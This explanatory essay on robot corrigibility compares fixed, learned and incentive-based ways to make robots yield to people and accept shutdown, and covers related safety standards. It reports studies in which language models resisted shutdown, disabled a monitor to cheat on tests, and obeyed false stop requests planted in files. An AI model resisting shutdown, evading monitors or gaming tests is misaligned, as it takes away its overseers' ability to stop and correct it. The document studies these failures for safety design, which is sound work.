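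ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would not cover the dancing robot in Cupertino, which ISO 10218 doesn't cover either. For robots in other settings, ISO refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

The rules for AI in safety functions are also still in draft. The 2024 ISO/IEC report only describes the available methods. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the report's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional functions that guard an AI system. The comment period on the draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

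In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into machinery law. The AI Act's requirements would otherwise have applied directly to machinery. The Commission must now add health and safety rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These rules must offer a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

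Under the same law, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker calls it, but not if it serves only convenience or user assistance. A learned controller that makes a robot arm yield would therefore probably count if the arm could trap someone's fingers when the controller failed, even if the company sold the yielding as a comfort feature. Whether the strictest rules then apply also depends on whether the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

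## Whether yielding amounts to reliable corrigibility

A test of yielding covers only the time when someone is holding the robot's arm, but corrigibility also depends on what the robot does before anyone reaches it and after they let go. For example, if a person guides the arm to take a cup off a loose shelf, the robot can pass a strict test of yielding and still put the cup back once the person has left the room.

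### The conditions

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they list four requirements for this. The table shows how a robot with a perfectly soft arm could fail each one.

| Condition | A failure that a soft arm does not prevent |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change the system or turn it off | Resuming the task when the person lets go |
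| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Reporting that the task is cancelled, then finishing it later |
| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | Working on with a force sensor stuck at zero |
| Preserve people's ability to correct the system, even as it changes itself or builds others | Choosing paths that keep the arm out of reach |

A compliant arm therefore helps with the first condition, and only while someone is touching it. Some of these failures require very little intelligence. For example, a robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA) that still has its old instruction can simply continue the task after the person lets go.

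*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets a narrower target. The agent should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The target leaves out repairing the button and passing the property on to other systems. If a hand on the arm takes the place of the button, a robot that yields and then stays stopped meets the first requirement, but its softness has no bearing on whether it tries to prevent or cause that contact.

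The second requirement is hard to meet because an agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Thornley proves that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. Suppose a robot scores 1 for each table it wipes and values each later table at 0.9 of the one before. All the tables after the present one are then worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 in total. If there is an even chance that somebody will switch the robot off after this table, avoiding that person is worth 4.5 tables. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it is worth 49.5. Designers can't just make the robot ignore later rewards, because it would then have no reason to fetch a cloth before wiping.

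Rewarding a robot for accepting shutdown can give it an incentive to prevent or cause the shutdown. If finishing the job scores 10 and being shut down scores 2, the robot gains by keeping people away from the button. If being shut down scores 15, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by swinging its arm near them. Soares and colleagues prove both effects in a simple model. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives in that model, but none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

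A later proposal uses the second effect. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, describes a system whose main goal is its own shutdown. If the system is too weak to reach that goal, it does the useful work its designers set as a second goal, but if it is strong enough to defeat its containment, it shuts itself down. A robot built this way would need an off-switch it couldn't reach, and people would have to ignore its attempts to provoke them into pressing the switch.

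### When stopping at once is wrong

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. He requires only that agents shut down on request in specified circumstances, and he drops the ban on agents causing their own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Thorstad is concerned with existential risk, but the point is easier to see with robots. A robot that is pouring boiling water should tip the kettle back before it stops, and a running humanoid may need to take another step.

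Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, describe the second case as a limit of their own emergency stop. In some brief states, such as the middle of a stride, an immediate stop may look impossible even though the robot could stop after continuing the movement, and their system doesn't evaluate the option of waiting.

Any exception that lets a robot delay a stop has to be narrow, because there is a reason to finish almost any task before stopping. If a robot may delay a stop to keep its balance, the software that grants the delay should have information about balance and none about the task. Long and colleagues' stop controller, for example, receives the robot's tilt, rotation, joint measurements and last command, but no task instruction or reference motion.

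### Two kinds of resistance

When a robot arm pulls back against a person, its controller may be treating the displacement as an error and correcting it, or its planner may be acting to keep the task going.

There is strong evidence that a robot can resist a person without having any information about people or shutdown. The humanoid controllers that Li and colleagues trained had no such information, yet the ordinary one resisted a pull, and training with pushes made it stiffer. A controller trained with a different reward yielded, so the resistance came from how the reward defined errors.

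Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of an agent that people can always switch off. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so they can do it whatever its goals are. A robot's motion controller doesn't know this either, but it controls motors, so it can hold off a person without planning to.

The second mechanism requires a system that can take an interruption into account when choosing what to do. In Palisade Research's robot-dog experiment, a language model controlling the dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

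Tests on software agents are much larger. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and had seven language models continue from there. The models could verify by digital signature that a request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers.

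Some models carried on after confirming the signature. In the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the refusals and delays came after a successful check. The models' reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished. Kimi K3 took a warning that its budget was running out as a reason to hurry, although the same message told it to stop. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, and none of these agents had a body. But a robot whose planner treats "stop" as "finish quickly" would endanger anyone with a hand under its gripper.

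Researchers disagree about what drives such behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of Palisade's earlier virtual tests. The model resisted shutdown to complete what it treated as its main goal, and it stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad makes a similar point about a larger version of that test, in which three of thirteen models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. A request to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent or less for two of them. The third, Grok 4, still resisted in 72 per cent of trials, and its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt ranked shutdown above every other instruction.

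These results are evidence against a general drive for self-preservation in current models. They are less reassuring about robots, because a person who grabs a robot's arm has no chance to reword the prompt. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown also reduced the robot dog's resistance in Palisade's simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

Timing helps distinguish the two mechanisms. A tracking controller resists only while something displaces the arm. A planner can act earlier, by taking a path on which nobody can reach the arm, or later, by waiting for the person to leave. Training that penalises interventions could make timing a less reliable guide, since it might produce evasive paths in a policy that does no explicit planning.

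### Yielding below the policy

One view is that yielding belongs in fixed code or hardware beneath the policy, because people most need to stop a robot when its policy is wrong. A layer that depends on the policy may fail at the same moment the policy does. A fixed layer also works from the first day, and engineers can read every line of its code.

*Human Control* (2023) models shutdown by separating an agent's decision to obey from whether the system actually shuts down. This covers agents that decide to obey but can't stop, for instance because they have created other agents that don't obey. The same separation can help the person, since a fixed layer can stop the motors even if the policy "decides" to continue.

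A mechanical clutch is the clearest example of yielding, because it slips at a set torque whatever the software commands. If a clutch in a robot's shoulder slips at 15 Nm and the hand is 0.6 m from the joint, a person can move the hand with 25 N of force, ignoring the weight of the arm.

*ReDex* (2026) does something similar in software for a robot hand. When an operator corrects the grip, the software switches the selected fingers to soft settings and replaces the policy's targets for those fingers with guidance targets. The frozen policy keeps running the other fingers, so the robot can go on holding an object while a person bends one finger into a better place. The method needs no new training. But when the operator lets go, the corrected fingers return to the policy's current targets.

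### Why balance and grasp may need learning

A fixed layer like the clutch also can't adjust to the situation. If the robot is holding a two-kilogram jug at arm's length, gravity already puts 11.8 Nm on the shoulder, so a downward touch of about 5 N makes the clutch slip and the jug fall. Safe yielding depends on what the robot is carrying, how it is standing and which way the person is pulling. The robot may have to tighten its fingers, bend its elbow and move a foot at the same time, and no engineer can write a rule for every combination.

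When an operator pressed a board against the hand of Do and colleagues' 70 kg humanoid, the robot leaned its trunk back and shifted its weight over its feet. A policy trained with forces on the upper body alone doesn't learn this response, because no push reaches the robot's legs in training. The demonstration covered one task, and the paper gives no success rate for it, but a soft wrist alone probably could not have kept the robot standing.

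A humanoid robot also needs coordinated control to stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict, from the robot's present state, whether a balancing stop controller would succeed. If the predicted chance of success drops too low, the robot stops before it reaches a state where stopping would fail. This is a physical counterpart to the condition that a system preserve people's ability to shut it down, and the robot needs no understanding to meet it.

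Their stop ends with both feet on the ground and both arms raised beside the body. That pose is sensible when nobody is touching the robot, but raising the arms pulls again on anyone who is holding its wrist or whose sleeve has caught in its hand. A robot that people may grab therefore needs a stop controller that also yields.

### Removing the reason to resist

Soares and colleagues would regard both fixed and learned yielding as incomplete. They think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable system may get around a restriction its designers thought was solid. They compare such restrictions to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. On this view, both kinds of yielding only determine what happens once a person has hold of the arm, and a planner with a reason to avoid being held will look for ways to do so.

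Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to remove the reason. The method takes an agent's existing goal and builds a new one from it:

1. Give the agent the option of refusing any stop or change of goal, at no cost.
2. Work out how valuable each action would be under the old goal if the agent refused.
3. Reward the agent with that value as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses or accepts.
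4. Add a small bonus for accepting, and make the agent pursue only this immediate reward.

As a formula, with δ for the bonus:

reward = value of the action if the agent refused stops + δ if it accepts them

Suppose that delivering a cup is worth 10. On the direct path, a person stops the robot half the time, which leaves it with nothing. A detour avoids the person but costs 1. With δ = 0.1, the values are:

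| Choice | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept stops | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse stops | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept stops | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the old goal, the robot would take the direct path and refuse to stop. If a fixed layer makes refusal impossible, the detour becomes the best choice, scoring 9 against 5 for the direct path. Forced yielding therefore gives the planner a reason to avoid people. Under the new goal, the best choice is to take the direct path and accept a stop.

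Hudson also proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to prefer actions that are hard to interrupt halfway. The agent receives its full reward before it starts to move, so a person who stops the arm mid-reach does not reduce that reward. Hudson shows that, when the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only goals that do not depend on an action's actual results can have this property.

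In Hudson's first experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid to reach a target. Some tiles could trigger an authorised shutdown and others an unauthorised one, and the agent could disable either kind. It was meant to disable only the unauthorised kind. Agents with the new goal mostly did this. Agents that Hudson programmed to accept every authorised stop almost never did, and neither did agents rewarded for being stopped.

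A second experiment gave three language models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of trials, and a prompt describing the new goal cut this to 1 per cent. They still tried to cheat in 92 per cent of trials, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction without making its goal a good one.

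Applying the idea to a robot raises three difficulties. The proof covers only stops that arrive through an approved channel, so the robot has to recognise a hand on its arm as such a stop. The agent also needs a good estimate of what would happen if it refused to stop, so some of its training has to include refusals. With a physical arm, refusing means continuing to push against a person, which is acceptable only in simulation.

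The third difficulty is that the transformation keeps whatever actions were best under refusal, including those that obstruct people by accident. Suppose a stiff arm places cups slightly more accurately, so the direct path is worth 10.2 with a stiff arm and 10 with a soft one. Under the new goal, the best option is then a stiff arm that accepts stops, worth 10.3. The planner gains nothing by resisting, but the person still can't move the arm. If an evasive path carries no penalty, the new goal doesn't rule it out, because evading and not evading are worth the same. Hudson therefore advises attaching at least a small penalty to interference with the stop channel.

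A rival approach trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce performance, because running longer is often useful. For example, a robot with no such preference would be as likely to let its battery run out halfway through a shift as to recharge it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate scores for deference, access to the off-switch, honesty, caution and the task, weighted so that the task can never outweigh the others. In the single-step version, the agent always waits for a person's approval before it acts. Nobody can approve 50 motor commands a second, so in a robot, waiting for approval could work only for larger steps, such as picking up a cup.

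### New situations, new training and detours

A fixed limit still applies in unfamiliar situations: a cap on motor torque holds whether the robot is wiping a table or falling down stairs. But the fixed response may be wrong there, as when a clutch releases and the robot drops a jug.

Learned responses adapt better but can fail without warning. Long and colleagues' stop controller stopped safely from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 states taken from recordings of human movement that it had not trained on. Success stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined gradually above that, with the limit of recovery at around 2 to 3 metres per second. On a real G1, the controller failed in 28 of 30 attempts during the hardest of five motions, compared with one to three of 30 during each of the three easiest. Before committing to a stop, the system checks two learned predictions,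 and if either is unfavourable it lets the robot go down with its joints damped. On familiar movements, the check wrongly approved 3.9 per cent of the stops that later failed. On unfamiliar movements, a simpler version of the check wrongly approved 18.5 per cent of them. A person hanging on the robot's arm would be a further change from its training conditions.

Removing the incentive works in unfamiliar situations only if the agent has learned its new goal correctly for them. Nayebi proves that small errors in the learned scores lead to a small probability of failure, but the single-step proof applies only if the error is small in every possible situation, including those absent from training. Biyani and colleagues found that one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, ignored 0.9 per cent of stop requests in the programming tasks and 11.7 per cent in the command-line tasks, which suggests how far behaviour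 can shift from one kind of task to another.

Later retraining is a reason to prefer a separate layer. Retraining the VLA can't alter a torque cap in the motor drives, but a policy that has learned to yield may stop doing so when developers train it further for accuracy. They then have to repeat the yielding tests, and a few hundred clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of around 1 per cent. Long and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training the stop controller separately from the task policy. The version trained on walking robots let the robot fall in 1.3 per cent of stops from other motions, while a version trained on other motions let it fall in 8 per cent of stops from walking.

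Retraining can also bring back an incentive. Developers who apply Hudson's transformation and then fine-tune the planner on completed deliveries alone reward the detour again. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, though developers can still check behavior over a limited number of steps.

A planner that can work around a lower layer is the hardest case for both fixed and learned yielding. It can avoid correction without changing any torque limit, by reaching for the shelf only when nobody is nearby. Even the hand in *ReDex* could work around a correction to a small extent, because the policy still receives the positions of the corrected fingers, and these can change what it commands the free fingers to do. That may help the hand keep its grip, or it may undo the correction. Only the third approach addresses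 the planner's reasons, and the evidence for it so far comes from grids and text.

### What the layers achieve together

The three positions are compatible, and a sensible design would combine them. Fixed limits on force and speed would sit in the motor drives, where the planner has no permission to change them. A learned motion controller would yield within those limits and keep the robot upright. Separate software would discard the old plan after a takeover and wait for a signal to resume. The planner's training would not reward avoiding any of these mechanisms.

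How much reliability the layers add depends on what the person needs. One working layer may be enough to prevent a crushed hand. If a fixed limit and a learned controller each fail in 5 per cent of holds, and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25 per cent. If both also rely on a force estimator that misses 1 per cent of holds, both fail in at least 1 per cent, so the fixed limit should not depend on that estimator.

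A takeover lasts only if every layer works. If the arm softens in 99 per cent of holds, the software detects 95 per cent of takeovers, and the planner stays stopped in 99 per cent, the takeover succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. Adding layers can make the robot safer to touch while making a complete takeover less likely to succeed.

Anyone should be able to stop the robot, but only authorised people should be able to redirect it. Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files that agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a real request, obeyed 26 of 32 false ones. Fable 5 obeyed only one false request, but without signatures it ignored 23 per cent of the real ones in the command-line tasks. A push on a robot's arm carries no signature, which is another reason for this rule.

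For a robot whose planner is an ordinary VLA, this combination deals with most of the resistance that researchers have measured, because that resistance comes from tracking errors and old instructions. It gives much weaker assurance for a robot controlled by a language model that can reason about being stopped. To test for evasion directly, developers could run the same task beside two people, one who often stops the robot and one who never does, and tell the planner which is which. Ordinary collision avoidance should keep the arm equally far from both. If the robot stayed farther from the person who stops it, or worked faster when that person turned away, its soft arm would be poor evidence of corrigibility.
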